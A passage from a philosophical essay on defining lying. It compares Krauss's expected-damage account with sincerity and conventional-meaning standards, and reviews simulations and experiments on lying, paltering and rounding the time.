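The expected damage, 0.39 − 0.6q, is zero at q = 0.65, the Brier threshold given earlier for a move from 0.5 to 0.8. At this midpoint, the listener's old and new credences are equally far from the speaker's, so she expects her assertion to help only if her credence is higher. A speaker who is 64% sure of rain and simply says "it will rain" therefore meets the worse-off requirement. This seems harsh, because people often speak that way when they are about that sure, but how harsh it is depends on how far an unqualified statement moves the listener. If he would move only to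 0.7, the threshold falls to 0.6, and if he would become certain, it rises to 0.75. She could avoid the problem by saying "probably", if that would bring him close to her own credence. The midpoint can also be below 0.5, so some statements that the speaker thinks are false don't meet the requirement. Krauss discusses one example, a falsehood meant to correct a listener's overconfidence.

### Benton's counterexamples

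Benton (2018), in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence*, replied with three cases, which the next table applies to rain. Benton specifies the starting credences but says only that the listener's credence shifts slightly, so the table's credences after the message are illustrative.

| Speaker's credence in rain | Listener's credence before | What she says | Listener's credence after | Expected damage | Requirement met? |
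|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | "It will stay dry" | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0.1 | "It will stay dry" | 0.05 | 0.0925 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | "It will rain" | 0.85 | 0.0025 | Yes |

Benton argues that a speaker who is certain of rain and says "it will stay dry" is surely lying. But if the listener is already certain that it will stay dry, his accuracy score is already the worst possible. The speaker cannot expect to make it worse, so by Krauss's requirement she is not lying. If he is only 90% sure, his score could still get a little worse, and the same words can be a lie. Krauss criticised the belief requirement for separating cases that belong together, and Benton thinks Krauss's own requirement does the same.

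The speaker who is 80% sure of rain raises the opposite problem. She is trying to tell the truth, but she meets the requirement because she expects the listener to end up slightly more confident than she is. Krauss need not call her a liar, since he offers the requirement as necessary, not sufficient. Benton answers that expected damage is also supposed to explain blame, so she would be as blameworthy as the liar if she expected to do as much damage.

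On the Brier score, the truthful speaker usually expects to do far less damage than the liar. The two speakers who do damage each move the listener by 0.05, but the liar expects to do 37 times as much. Even if the truthful speaker made her listener certain, she would expect damage of only 0.04. But on the logarithmic score she would expect infinite damage, because she thinks there is a 20% chance that he would be certain of a falsehood. How much she is to blame therefore depends on which score is used, and Krauss leaves that choice open.

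Krauss answers each case in the dissertation. He says that calling the first one a lie assumes the belief requirement. He adds that most philosophers, who think lying requires an intention to deceive, should not call it a lie either, because nobody can intend to change a credence that she knows is stuck at 0. To show that the same speaker can be lying to one audience and not to another, he imagines a woman in a white sweater who says it is blue, first to people who can see it and then to people who are blind.

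These replies are only partly convincing. A person needs no theory about belief to judge that the speaker is lying to the man who is already certain. Marsili also points out that nearly every definition counts this case as a lie, including those that require an intention to deceive, because the speaker's words give the man another reason to keep his false belief. The sweater example shows that the audience can matter, but it will persuade only those who already think lying requires trying to deceive.

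### Changing the baseline or the account of trust

Marsili's point suggests comparing the listener's accuracy with what it would have been if the speaker had told the truth. Suppose that, as in the original rain example, the listener treats the speaker's words as four times as likely if they are true as if they are false. If his credence in rain starts at 0.1, "it will stay dry" lowers it to 0.03, while "it will rain" would have raised it to 0.31. The damage from the lie is 0.14 compared with his prior and 0.47 compared with hearing the truth.

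This doesn't help with the man whose credence is exactly 0. Conditionalization never raises a credence of 0, so he would have ignored the truth as well. Krauss fairly objects that rational people are certain of very little. If the man's credence in rain is 0.001, the lie lowers it to 0.00025 and meets the requirement, which removes the odd difference between Benton's first two cases.

But the amount of damage is still odd. It is only 0.0015 compared with the man's prior and 0.0075 compared with telling him the truth, so the liar gets the least blame when her listener is most firmly mistaken. The damage is large only if the baseline includes evidence strong enough to change his mind. If she could have shown him a radar image that moved his probability to 0.9, the damage from her lie is 0.99.

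Using the speaker's own credence as the baseline would also make the damage large, but it would be too strict, because any message that left the listener with a different credence would count as harmful. A speaker who is 70% sure of rain and moves the listener from 50% to 80% would be doing damage even though she brings him closer to her own view.

A richer account of trust doesn't resolve the first case either. Krauss and Benton agree that a listener can trust someone without changing his credence. Krauss's example is a close friend who tells you that a metre is longer than a yard. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) models the listener as updating as if the message came from a mixture of two sources, with weight τ on the source as described to him and 1 − τ on another. If the other source is equally likely to say "it will rain" whatever the weather, then in the original rain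 example full trust raises the listener's credence from 0.5 to 0.8, a τ of one half raises it to 0.65, and no trust leaves it at 0.5. A listener whose credence starts at 0 stays at 0 at every level of trust.

Trust matters more for the truthful speaker who is 80% sure. Krauss replies that the listener doesn't know the speaker's credence and may think she would say "it will rain" even if she were less sure than he is. He then has no reason to change his credence, and she expects no damage. This is plausible for many conversations, but Benton stipulates that she expects him to change it, and he can do so without misjudging her. Suppose she says "it will rain" whenever her credence is at least 0.75, and it averages 0.9 on those days. A listener who knows this and defers to her moves to 0.9. On a day when she is only 80% sure, she expects that move to make him worse off by 0.01.

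She does expected damage because the same sentence has to cover many different credences. Changing the baseline doesn't remove the damage, since both silence and "there is an 80% chance of rain" would have left him at 0.8. Judging her habit instead of the single statement would clear her, because over all the days when she says "it will rain", moving him from 0.8 to 0.9 improves his expected score by an average of 0.01. But Krauss wants to judge single statements. He offers to add a rule that nobody lies by saying what she believes. This would clear her of lying but not of the blame that comes with expected damage, and it would bring back a condition on the speaker's belief, though a weaker one than he rejected.

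### A simulation of partial lies

Krauss considers one statement at a time, but in *Lying, more or less*, Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer (2020) use computer simulations to study what happens when a liar keeps talking and the listener keeps checking. They accept Benton's criticisms and use Marsili's condition instead of Krauss's. In their terms, a categorical liar is certain that her statement is false, while a partial liar only thinks it more likely false than true. They blame Krauss's 51% speaker for misleading people or telling a partial truth, not for lying. They also measure the actual damage to the listener, because they are interested in the consequences for the listener rather than the liar's guilt.

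In their game a magician has 11 coins that look alike. One never lands heads, the next lands heads 10% of the time, and so on up to one that always does. He picks a coin and tosses it 500 times, announcing before each toss how it will land. The player knows the 11 biases and starts by giving each coin the same probability. In each round she updates on his announcement, sees the toss and updates again. Her trust in him is

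τ = (correct announcements + 1) / (all announcements + 2)

Trust therefore starts at 0.5. It would rise to 0.8 after three correct announcements, then fall to 0.33 if seven wrong ones followed. If a coin lands heads with probability b and her trust is τ, she expects him to announce "heads" with probability τb + (1 − τ)(1 − b). At a trust of 0.5, this probability is 0.5 for every coin, so she ignores him. As her trust approaches 0, she takes each announcement to mean nearly the opposite.

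The magician lies in one of three ways. A simple liar announces the less likely side. A gambler tosses the coin in secret, announces the opposite of what he sees, and then tosses it again in front of the player. A clairvoyant knows how the coin will land and announces the opposite. Trpin and colleagues also varied how often he lies, from never to always in steps of 10%. They ran each combination 1,000 times, for a total of 363,000 simulations, along with control runs in which the player ignored him. They scored her on all 11 coins with Brier's original formula, which gives scores from 0 to 2.

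When the magician lied constantly, the most damaging lies were those he was more than 60% but less than 90% sure were false. The effect was clearest with simple lying. The player soon learned to reverse the announcements of a magician who was certain he was lying, and to ignore one who was lying about a nearly fair coin. When his certainty was between these extremes, she could tell that he was untrustworthy but used that knowledge poorly. If he lied less than about 80% of the time, her trust stayed near 0.5 and most of the damage disappeared.

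Suppose the coin lands heads 80% of the time and a simple liar always says "tails". He is right one time in five, so the listener's trust in him settles near 0.2, and she takes each "tails" as a sign that the coin favours heads. Each announcement raises the odds that the coin lands heads 90% of the time, rather than 80%, by about 9%. Seeing the toss lowers those odds by only about 4% on average, so after enough rounds she is nearly certain of the wrong coin. She goes wrong by treating each "tails" as new evidence, although he says it whatever the coin does.

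This also explains why the style of lying matters so much. The gambler's announcements depend on fresh tosses and the clairvoyant's on the upcoming toss, so both carry new information. Across all coins and lying frequencies, the player failed to reach 95% confidence in the true coin in 44% of cases with simple lying, 7% with the gambler and none with the clairvoyant.

Part of the result depends on the choice of coins. The player is hardly misled about the 90% coin because the only more extreme coin always lands heads, and the first tails rules it out. If there had been a 95% coin, she would have settled on it by the same arithmetic, though the error would have been smaller.

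Partial truths did almost exactly as much damage as partial lies. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time, the player's trust is about 0.7 in a magician who always says "heads" and about 0.3 in one who always says "tails". Under the player's formula, both announcements mean the same thing. This result supports Krauss's worry about unqualified statements made without much confidence, even though Trpin and colleagues reject his definition.

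The player usually had the best average score when she ignored the magician. The simulations in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) are consistent with this, because agents who revised their trust in a source did about as well as agents who kept it fixed, and sometimes worse. But when the player listened and did reach high confidence in the true coin, in more than 70% of cases she got there sooner than if she had ignored him. When she listened to simple lying, she failed to reach even 50% confidence in the true coin in 19% of cases, which never happened when she ignored him.

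Trpin and colleagues also tried a version in which the player trusts the magician by default for the first rounds, as people tend to do. Lies in the middle range were still the worst. In both versions, the player learns immediately whether each announcement was right. Trpin and colleagues acknowledge that many real statements can be checked only much later or never, and that a liar can build up trust before exploiting it.

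The simulation suggests that over a long series of statements, partial liars may deserve more blame than outright ones. Krauss's measure gives the opposite ranking for a single statement, because the expected damage, 0.39 − 0.6q, is greatest when the speaker is certain that her statement is false. Krauss bases blame on the damage a speaker expects to do, so the simulation would reverse his ranking only for liars who foresee how their listeners will respond.

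## Rival standards: what the speaker believes and what the words mean

To estimate how much she will damage her listener's predictions, a speaker has to guess what he already thinks and how far he will trust her. Most people judge honesty with much less information. They ask whether she believed what she said, which is the sincerity standard, or whether her words were true in their usual sense. Neither question depends on how the listener's credences change.

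### Sincerity for uncertain speakers

Requiring a liar to believe that her statement is false fails to count many uncertain speakers as liars, as Krauss pointed out. Marsili agrees, but his alternative depends only on the speaker. In his example, Kermit has a credence of 0.25 that there are chocolate cookies in the jar and tells Elmo that there are some. Kermit doesn't meet the traditional requirement, because he doesn't fully believe that there are none. He does meet Marsili's comparative insincerity condition, which requires a liar to be more confident that her statement is false than that it is true, meaning that her credence in it is noticeably below 0.5.

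This condition gives the same answer for every listener. A speaker who is 60% sure of rain and says "it will rain" is sincere, whereas on Krauss's account she could be lying to one listener but not to another. She can also follow the rule without predicting anyone's response. Marsili adds that the condition is unclear when the speaker's confidence is near 0.5, where ordinary judgement is also unclear, and becomes clearer as she approaches certainty.

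A stricter view holds that people can lie only about what they know to be false. Marsili's *Lying* argues against this with a story about twins. Pinocchio owes a classmate 15 liras, has 20 in a hidden pocket, and says he doesn't have 15 on him. His twin Bucocchio, in another town, says the same to his own creditor, but some of his money has fallen through a hole he hasn't noticed. If he has lost more than 5 liras, his statement is true. Otherwise it is false, but his belief that it is false is right only by luck, so he doesn't know it.

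Marsili thinks both twins lied and are equally to blame, because they acted on the same beliefs with the same aim. This is the best argument for a sincerity standard. A hole that Bucocchio couldn't have known about seems irrelevant to his honesty, but it matters a great deal to any standard based on the listener's actual accuracy, because if the money has gone and the creditor believes him, the creditor ends up better informed. Krauss's measure of expected damage treats the twins alike because it uses the speaker's credence.

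### Whether a definition must match ordinary judgement

Marsili and Krauss also disagree about what a definition of lying is for. Krauss wants it to identify what is wrong with lying. Marsili replies that it can't do that unless it first matches ordinary judgements about which statements are lies. If all lies are wrong in the same distinctive way, then a requirement meant to capture that wrong is refuted by a single lie that doesn't meet it, because the requirement can't explain why that lie is wrong. Benton gives an example of a lie that doesn't meet Krauss's requirement, in which the listener is already certain of the falsehood.

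The argument is sound if the aim is to define the everyday concept. A theorist could instead design a new concept for ethics or law that need not match everyday usage. Marsili accepts that this would be coherent but considers it a different project from the one Krauss joined. Designing a new concept may better describe what the accuracy view as a whole is doing, since the view covers bacteria and the everyday concept of lying does not.

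Marsili ends with a compromise. Every lie violates a norm of sincerity, and the surer the speaker is that her words are false, the more serious the violation. Most lies are also attempts to deceive, and the blame for that depends on how much damage the speaker expects to do. A speaker who gives rain a 10% chance and says "it will rain" is equally insincere whether or not she thinks the listener will believe her, but she expects to do damage only if she thinks he will. Krauss's 51% speaker is sincere but expects to do damage, so she is not lying, although she may be deceiving. Separating the two kinds of blame helps explain why people hesitate over her case.

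Under the compromise, some lies may still be justified overall. Marsili treats insincerity as a reason against speaking that other reasons can outweigh, unlike Augustine and Kant, who held that lying is always wrong.

### Why sincerity may not be enough

The man who believes in his useless tonic satisfies any norm of sincerity, but he may lack the virtue that the philosopher Bernard Williams called Accuracy. Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) is less concerned with defining truth than with two virtues of truthful people, Accuracy and Sincerity. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Williams explained the need for these virtues with a "fictional genealogy", an imagined history of how people came to need truthfulness.

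Levine, in *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities*, describes Sincerity as sharing what one believes. Accuracy is the effort to find out what is true, as opposed to what one wishes or has heard. It is a virtue in how people form beliefs, so it differs from having accurate credences, which a careless person can have by luck. Sincerity doesn't help listeners much if the speaker's beliefs are fantasies, and careful inquiry doesn't help them much if she keeps the results to herself. The New York Review of Books gives the example of someone who sincerely believes that cigarettes are harmless because he has wishfully ignored the best evidence. In a passage quoted in Friends Journal's *Making Peace*, Williams says that when a hearer has to rely on her, a conscientious speaker will say what she believes and do her best to make sure it is true.

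The Brier score can separate the two virtues. Suppose a speaker glances at a dark cloud, becomes 90% sure of rain, says exactly that, and the listener adopts her figure. If the afternoon stays dry, his penalty is 0.81. His credence matches hers, so none of the penalty comes from a gap between them. If she had first checked a radar image that lowered her credence to 20%, and had reported that just as frankly, his penalty would have been 0.04.

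Marsili's condition and Krauss's both use the credence the speaker has, so neither can detect her carelessness. Scoring the listener against the facts does detect it, but a careful speaker who was unlucky gets the same bad score.

Dougherty (2024), in *Honesty and the Truth*, argues that truth is part of the concept of honesty. He opposes what he calls subjectivism, the view that honesty concerns the facts only as the speaker sees them. On his account, someone who says that Girish was playing the trumpet at 10 last night is honest only if she intends to say what is the case. An honest act must therefore aim at the truth, and it can succeed or fail in that aim. Beliefs also aim at the truth, and the best beliefs are true. Dougherty concludes by the same reasoning that an ideally honest act expresses the truth, not just what the speaker takes to be true.

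A subjectivist could reply that honest people aim only to express their beliefs. Dougherty answers that believing something means believing it to be true, so nobody can intend to express a belief without intending to express a truth. Even someone who says only that she believes her friend is innocent is trying to state a truth about her own mind.

On this account, a sincere mistake is still honest. A speaker who makes one may even have been completely honest, meaning as honest as she could be, but she has fallen short of ideal honesty. Dougherty compares her to someone who controls himself by staying out of a shop full of unhealthy food, whereas a person with ideal self-control could go in and still resist.

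Dougherty's best support for this conclusion is that people value honesty mainly because it lets them rely on others to learn about the world, and only partly because it tells them what others think. The accuracy view starts from the same interest. But the step from this aim to an ideal of honesty is less certain. If a faulty machine gives a careful doctor a wrong test result and she reports it, a working machine would have made her report more useful, but it is hard to see how it would have made her more honest. Dougherty's claim is more plausible for a person's character than for a single statement, since nobody can reliably tell the truth without being good at finding it. Even his ideal concerns only what the speaker expresses, and a listener who disbelieves her may learn nothing.

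### Lies as a matter of accepted meaning

Sobel defines lying by comparing the accepted meaning of a message with the state of the world. In his model, nature picks a state θ, which the sender observes. For every set of possible states Θ₀, there is a message that everyone understands to mean "the true state is in Θ₀". When the sender uses that message, it is

- a lie if θ is not in Θ₀
- true if θ is in Θ₀
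- the whole truth if θ is the only state in Θ₀

If a student scored 31 out of 50 in an exam, "I got more than 40" is a lie, "I got more than 20" is true, and "I got 31" is the whole truth. A message with no accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie. The definition does not depend on the listener's inferences, either player's interests, or any intention to deceive, so it classifies most ironic remarks as lies. This is a real drawback, since few people would call them that.

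The main practical advantage of a standard based on conventional meaning is that someone with the exam results and a dictionary could classify all the student's statements without asking what anyone thought. This advantage depends on what counts as the true state. Sobel's sender sees the state directly, so her beliefs match the facts. If she could be mistaken, his definition would go by what she believes, and a checker would have to find that out. Sobel acknowledges that a law against lying would need an objective standard.

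This standard can differ greatly from the accuracy view in sales talk. Suppose hotels deserve one, two or three stars, every hotel adds two stars in its advertisements, and every traveller knows this. A traveller who reads "five stars" correctly concludes that the hotel deserves three. The advertisement is a lie by Sobel's definition, but it deceives nobody. Sobel gives inflated product claims and letters of recommendation as examples and notes that people sometimes call this kind of lying "puffery".

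A more general result applies to what economists call cheap talk, in which messages affect payoffs only through the listener's response. Sobel shows that the messages in any equilibrium can be swapped without changing the outcome, provided the listener's interpretation changes with them. Suppose a speaker always says correctly whether it will rain, and the listener believes her. Now suppose she says "dry" before rain and "rain" before dry weather, to a listener who has learned to reverse her words. His forecasts are perfect in both cases, even though everything she says in the second is a lie. We therefore can't tell from the listener's accuracy which statements are lies.

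The two standards do agree about a listener whom Sobel calls credulous, meaning one who updates as if he had learned for certain that the accepted meaning of each message was true. Suppose a die has landed on 4. If the speaker says it landed on an even number, his probability for 4 rises from 1/6 to 1/3, and his logarithmic score improves by one bit. If she says it landed on an odd number, his probability for 4 falls to 0 and his score to minus infinity. In general,

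gain from a true message = −log₂(prior probability of its accepted meaning)

A true message either improves a credulous listener's predictions or leaves them unchanged, at least on the logarithmic score over all the states. Any lie gives him the worst possible score. When the standards disagree, the listener has taken the words to mean more than their accepted meaning, less than it, or something else.

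### Whether meaning is more than what listeners infer

Sobel takes accepted meanings as given, but in Skyrms's models a signal has only the meaning it acquires through use. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* gives the example of someone who points to a dog 80% of the times she says "dog" and to a tree the other 20%. She may be using a word that means "dog" and lying 20% of the time. But if a signal means whatever a receiver can infer from it, her word means "dog with probability 0.8, tree with probability 0.2", and she never lies.

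Abram Demski, who writes on LessWrong, took this as a reason to reject the theory that a signal means just the information a listener can infer from it. On that theory, once the prey have learned about the predatory firefly's imitation, the flash means "a mate or possibly a predator", so the predator's flash is correct. Demski objects that the theory cannot account for the ordinary idea of lying.

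He also objects that the theory can't separate what someone says from what they imply. In his example, Alice wonders why she never sees Cedrick any more, and Bob tells her that Cedrick is married now. Alice infers both that Cedrick is married and that the marriage somehow keeps him away, but Bob stated only the first. If a theory considers only how her probabilities change, both count as part of what his words mean.

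The same problem affects logical words. People who assert that a implies b usually also believe both a and b, so a listener who reasons only by association can't tell "a implies b" from "a and b". Even adding "literally" wouldn't help, because if the word meant only what people associate with it, speakers who used it for emphasis would turn it into just another word for emphasis.

One possible repair takes a signal's meaning from situations where the sender and receiver have the same interests, and counts departures from that meaning as lies. Demski finds this promising but doubts that it works. It is unclear how "our interests conflict" could get its meaning from situations where they don't. Shared interests also don't remove implications, since Bob's remark would suggest just as much if he and Alice wanted the same thing.

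The best reply to Demski came from one of his readers, who started from the fact that people hold each other responsible for what they assert. To do this, a community needs a rule about when someone may properly use a sentence. The rule can't require that every inference listeners tend to draw be correct, because speakers would have too few sentences for the situations they need to describe. Listeners would also adjust their expectations to the rule, which would change the inferences it had to cover, and the process would never settle. The community therefore enforces only some of the inferences, and those are the literal meaning. People would call Bob a liar if Cedrick were single, but probably not if Cedrick were married and staying away for some other reason.

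The reply also explains why literal meanings combine in regular ways. Someone who has never seen a maroon hexagon can understand the phrase from its two words, and people can combine several speakers' statements into an argument only if each statement contributes something definite. A community therefore has good reason to enforce inferences that combine predictably.

This is a plausible account of where literal meaning comes from, and it keeps probabilities. But it gives up the idea that meaning is only what listeners infer, because it adds a social practice that selects some of the inferences. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao reach a related conclusion about much simpler signals in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*. They argue that theorists discussing models of such signals already rely on a notion of content richer than information alone, especially when false content matters. They define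 "functional content" to make that notion precise.

An account of lying needs literal meaning, even though the accuracy view can be used without it to judge whether a signal misleads. Krauss's requirement, for example, covers only what the speaker asserted, so we have to separate what Bob asserted from what he implied to know which of Alice's credences to score.

### Coleman and Kay's eight stories

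Marsili wants a definition to match ordinary judgement, which several experiments have tested. In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed that people compare possible lies with a typical lie, which has three elements: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and she intends to deceive. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of these elements, and asked readers whether the character had lied and how sure they were that others would agree. They combined the two answers into a score from 1 (very sure it is not a lie) to 7 (very sure it is).

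In their summary, quoted on hellog (2016), a blog about the history of English, the story with all three elements got by far the highest score and the story with none got by far the lowest. The speaker's belief mattered most, then the intention to deceive, and actual falsity least. Sobel notes that people most often saw lies in the four stories where the speaker thought her words were false. He takes this as support for his definition, which ignores intentions.

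Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, repeated the study online with 120 Indonesian speakers. He translated the stories with small changes and dropped 18 people who misjudged the two clearest cases. The table gives the mean scores of the other 102.

| Story | False? | Believed false? | Intent to deceive? | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man who ate a cake denies it | yes | yes | yes | 6.89 |
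| A guest politely praises a dismal dinner party | yes | yes | no | 5.25 |
| A boy hides his plans with a statement that he wrongly thinks is true | yes | no | yes | 5.05 |
| A nurse mixes up two patients' operations | yes | no | no | 4.59 |
| A girl pretends to be ill to avoid a test, and turns out to be ill | no | yes | yes | 3.27 |
| A woman avoids a question about seeing her ex-boyfriend by saying, truthfully, that he has been ill | no | no | yes | 3.22 |
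| An employee with football tickets calls in sick, and turns out to be ill | no | yes | no | 1.63 |
| A chess player truthfully says who moved a pawn | no | no | no | 1.24 |

All four false statements scored higher than all four true ones. On average, falsity added 3.1 points, intent to deceive 1.4 and disbelief only 0.7. According to Adha, speakers of English, Arabic and Spanish all give the most weight to belief. A Hungarian study put intention first, but he thinks its data also favour belief. The studies differed most in their scores for particular stories. The story of the girl who turned out to be ill scored 3.27 in Indonesia but between 4.67 and 5.95 in the earlier studies. The nurse's story scored 4.59 in Indonesia but between 1.94 and 2.97 among American, Arab and Hungarian respondents.

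The stories differ too much for these figures to measure each element precisely. The employee already had a slight stomach ache when he called, so many readers may have thought he believed what he said. Some Indonesian respondents said the nurse was pretending to know the answer, which would make her insincere rather than mistaken. Still, the large gap between countries suggests that Marsili's condition fits the English word "lie" better than the Indonesian word *bohong*.

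### Whether a lie has to be false

Turri and Turri, in *The Truth about Lying*, criticised Coleman and Kay for comparing stories that differed in many ways and for using participants who knew the purpose of the study. Their own experiments used small variations of a single story, in which federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. He thinks she is at her brother's house, but she is at the grocery store. In the honest version, he says she is at her brother's. In the dishonest version, he tries to protect her by saying she is at the grocery store, and so accidentally tells the truth.

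In the first experiment, 170 people in the United States each read one version. Half the groups answered yes or no to whether Jacob lied, and the other half to whether he told the truth. Of those who read the dishonest version, 78% said he lied or did not tell the truth, compared with 8% of those who read the honest one. This supports the traditional view that a lie can be true.

Turri and Turri suspected that people were using the word "lie" to express disapproval or to describe how things looked to Jacob. So in a second experiment, with 167 people, they offered four answers, which combined whether Jacob had tried to tell the truth or a lie with whether he had succeeded or failed. They also varied where he thought Mary was, so that some honest statements were true and some dishonest ones false. When his statement was dishonest but true, 88% said he had tried to tell a lie and failed, and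 only 5% said he had succeeded. When it was dishonest and false, 95% said he had succeeded in telling a lie.

Turri and Turri anticipated the objection that a failed lie might still be a lie. In a third experiment, 80 people said whether Jacob's words were objectively true or false, then chose between "He tried to lie and actually did lie" and "He tried to lie but only thinks he lied". If his words were false, 90% said that he actually lied, compared with 10% if they were true. Turri and Turri concluded that a lie has to be false.

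In *Lying despite telling the truth*, Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann reply that these results are compatible with the traditional view, given how people interpret questions in conversation. They report three experiments of their own that support that view. People may have understood "succeeded in telling a lie" as "succeeded in misleading the agents", which Jacob did not do. Dougherty points out that "a lie" is also ambiguous. It can mean the act of lying or the false thing someone says, so Jacob could have lied without producing a lie in the second sense. This explains the second experiment, which used the phrase "tell a lie", better than the third, which used the verb. But the third experiment asked about objective truth just beforehand, which may have led people to judge the words instead of the speaker.

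According to Marsili, later research shows that people consistently regard insincere but true statements as lies, and Turri and Turri now make the weaker claim that only a typical lie has to be false, which is close to Coleman and Kay's view. For English speakers, the evidence now favours sincerity as the main test, though an insincere statement is a clearer example of a lie if it is also false.

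None of these experiments measured how well informed the listener ended up, but Jacob's story is a useful test of the accuracy view. In the first experiment, he insincerely told the agents exactly where Mary was, and they found and arrested her. If they believed him, their credences became more accurate, yet most people thought he had lied. The nurse gave the doctor false information, but most American respondents thought she had not lied. The listener's actual accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what English speakers call a lie. Expected damage is a better guide in both cases, since Jacob expected to mislead the agents and the nurse expected to inform the doctor.

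The ordinary concept of lying may also matter less for blame than Marsili thinks. Turri and Turri note that the public was hardly more forgiving of Bill Clinton after learning that his statements about Monica Lewinsky were misleading but not, in their view, lies. They suggest that public debate should focus less on whether politicians have lied and more on whether they are dishonest and deceptive.

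## True statements that mislead and false ones that help

In January 1998 the journalist Jim Lehrer asked Bill Clinton about his relationship with Monica Lewinsky, and Clinton replied, "There is not a sexual relationship." The affair had ended months earlier, so the present tense made his answer true, but Lehrer and many viewers took it to mean that there had never been an affair. Clinton told the truth by the standards of sincerity and accepted meaning, but he misled everyone who believed him on the accuracy view.

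*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) uses this exchange to introduce paltering, the active use of true statements to create a false impression. Unlike a liar, a palterer says things that are true, and unlike someone who merely keeps quiet, she speaks in order to change the listener's mind.

### How much damage a palter does

In their main face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played a landowner negotiating a sale with a buyer who secretly worked for the experimenters. The land was worth far more for commercial development than for housing. The sellers knew that the buyer ran a home-building firm, and their instructions prompted them to ask whether he would use the land commercially. All the buyers planned to, but only some admitted it. Others falsely said they planned to build homes, and others paltered with remarks such as "We have only ever developed residential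 property before."

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who then expected commercial use | Average lowest price they would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

None of the differences between the palter and the lie was statistically significant. In this experiment, a true sentence appears to have misled the sellers about as much as a false one. But the experimenters did not ask the sellers what they expected before the buyer spoke, and many may already have assumed that the buyer, a home builder, would build homes. The figures therefore measure how much worse off the sellers were than if they had heard the truth, but not how far the palter moved them from their prior beliefs.

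In a later experiment, 98 pairs of online participants negotiated a similar sale by chat. Buyers told to palter left 83% of sellers with the wrong idea about the land's use, compared with 38% for buyers told to be honest, though many of the latter were not honest. Among buyers who reached a deal, those told to palter made about $1.6 million more. But 15% of their negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 2% for the other buyers, and their average profit across all negotiations was no higher.

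Palterers judge themselves more kindly than their victims do. In the chat experiment, buyers in the paltering group rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, after learning the truth, rated it at 2.8. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. Each could admit this or mislead the buyer. Some could mislead by lying, with an 80% chance of a sale, and others by paltering, describing how well the car had started in the cold, with a 60% chance. Although paltering was less likely to produce a sale, 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie.

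Rogers and colleagues also surveyed 184 executives, of whom 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations and 21% said they lied. This survey needs more caution than the experiments. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about the paper's data sources, reports that three of the four authors who responded said the fourth, Francesca Gino, had helped collect the survey data. Gino has faced accusations of data fraud over other papers, which she denies. The same three said she did not collect data for any of the experiments.

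### Whether it is better to mislead than to lie

The philosopher Jennifer Saul concludes that a speaker who is going to mislead someone "might as well just go ahead and lie". Many people think instead that a speaker who has to deceive someone should at least avoid saying anything false. One argument for their view is that a misled listener shares the blame, since he drew the false conclusion himself. Webber (2013), in *Liar!*, rejects this argument for two reasons, both from Saul. Listeners have to assume that a speaker is cooperating, so they can't simply decline to draw the conclusions her words suggest. And harming someone does not generally become less bad because the victim was partly responsible.

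Webber thinks this goes too far, because lying damages a speaker's credibility more than misleading does. He distinguishes trust in what a person asserts from trust in what she implies. Someone who learns that Bob's remark about Cedrick's marriage was misleading should stop relying on Bob's hints, but can still believe his answers to direct questions. If Bob lied about the marriage, his answers are unreliable too, and so are his hints, because they depend on the statements he makes. Webber adds that if the boy who cried wolf had only hinted at wolves, the villagers could still have believed him when he finally said that one had come.

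Webber's real-life example is a television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked the former British Home Secretary Michael Howard the same yes-or-no question twelve times. Howard kept evading it, which made it obvious that he was trying to mislead. But he never gave a false answer, and Webber thinks his refusal to do so may even have made his plain statements more credible. By the same reasoning, Webber places bullshitting between misleading and lying, because a bullshitter can't be relied on to say only what she believes but may still avoid saying what she thinks is false.

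In experiments by Rogers and colleagues, sellers who learned the truth lost about as much trust in palterers as in liars. These results seem to count against Webber, but the sellers rated their overall trust in the buyer. Webber expects a difference in whether they would believe the buyer's answer to a direct yes-or-no question, which the experiments didn't measure. He is also arguing about how people should respond, which may differ from how they do respond.

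Webber's argument is compatible with the accuracy view, even though the palter and the lie get nearly the same score on that view. He condemns lies more severely because they destroy a way of checking what someone has said, which makes people less accurate in future. This argument is about a practice, and Goldman's measure covers practices. Someone who holds the accuracy view therefore has a reason to discourage lying more than paltering in general, but no reason to think that Clinton's viewers were any better informed than if he had lied.

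### Strangers asked the time

False statements that inform people are common too. Someone whose watch shows 3:08 will often say that it is 3:10. Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber, in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, tried to find out why by asking strangers in France for the time. They did not look at the time on the strangers' watches, so they worked out how many people rounded from the answers alone. If nobody rounded, 20% of answers would be multiples of five minutes. The share of people who round is therefore

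share of rounders = (percentage of answers that are multiples of five − 20) / 80

| Who was asked, and how | Share of rounders |
|---|---|
| Students with analogue watches | 97% |
| Students with digital watches | 57% |
| Shoppers, with no reason given | 94% |
| Shoppers, by someone setting his watch | 49% |
| Walkers, 16 to 30 minutes before the asker's appointment | 97% |
| Walkers, less than 15 minutes before it | 75% |

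Laziness alone doesn't explain the rounding, because more than half of the people with digital watches rounded, even though rounding takes extra work on a digital watch and is easy on an analogue one. Distrust of their watches' accuracy to the minute can't be the whole explanation either, because shoppers rounded about half as often when the asker was holding a watch that he wanted to set. In the last experiment, the asker mentioned an appointment without saying that the exact time mattered. Fewer people rounded when the appointment was so close that two minutes could make a difference.

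Van der Henst and colleagues conclude that helpful speakers care more about what the hearer can use than about strict truth. A rounded time is easier to take in, and someone with a 3:30 appointment would conclude from either "3:08" or "3:10" that he has plenty of time.

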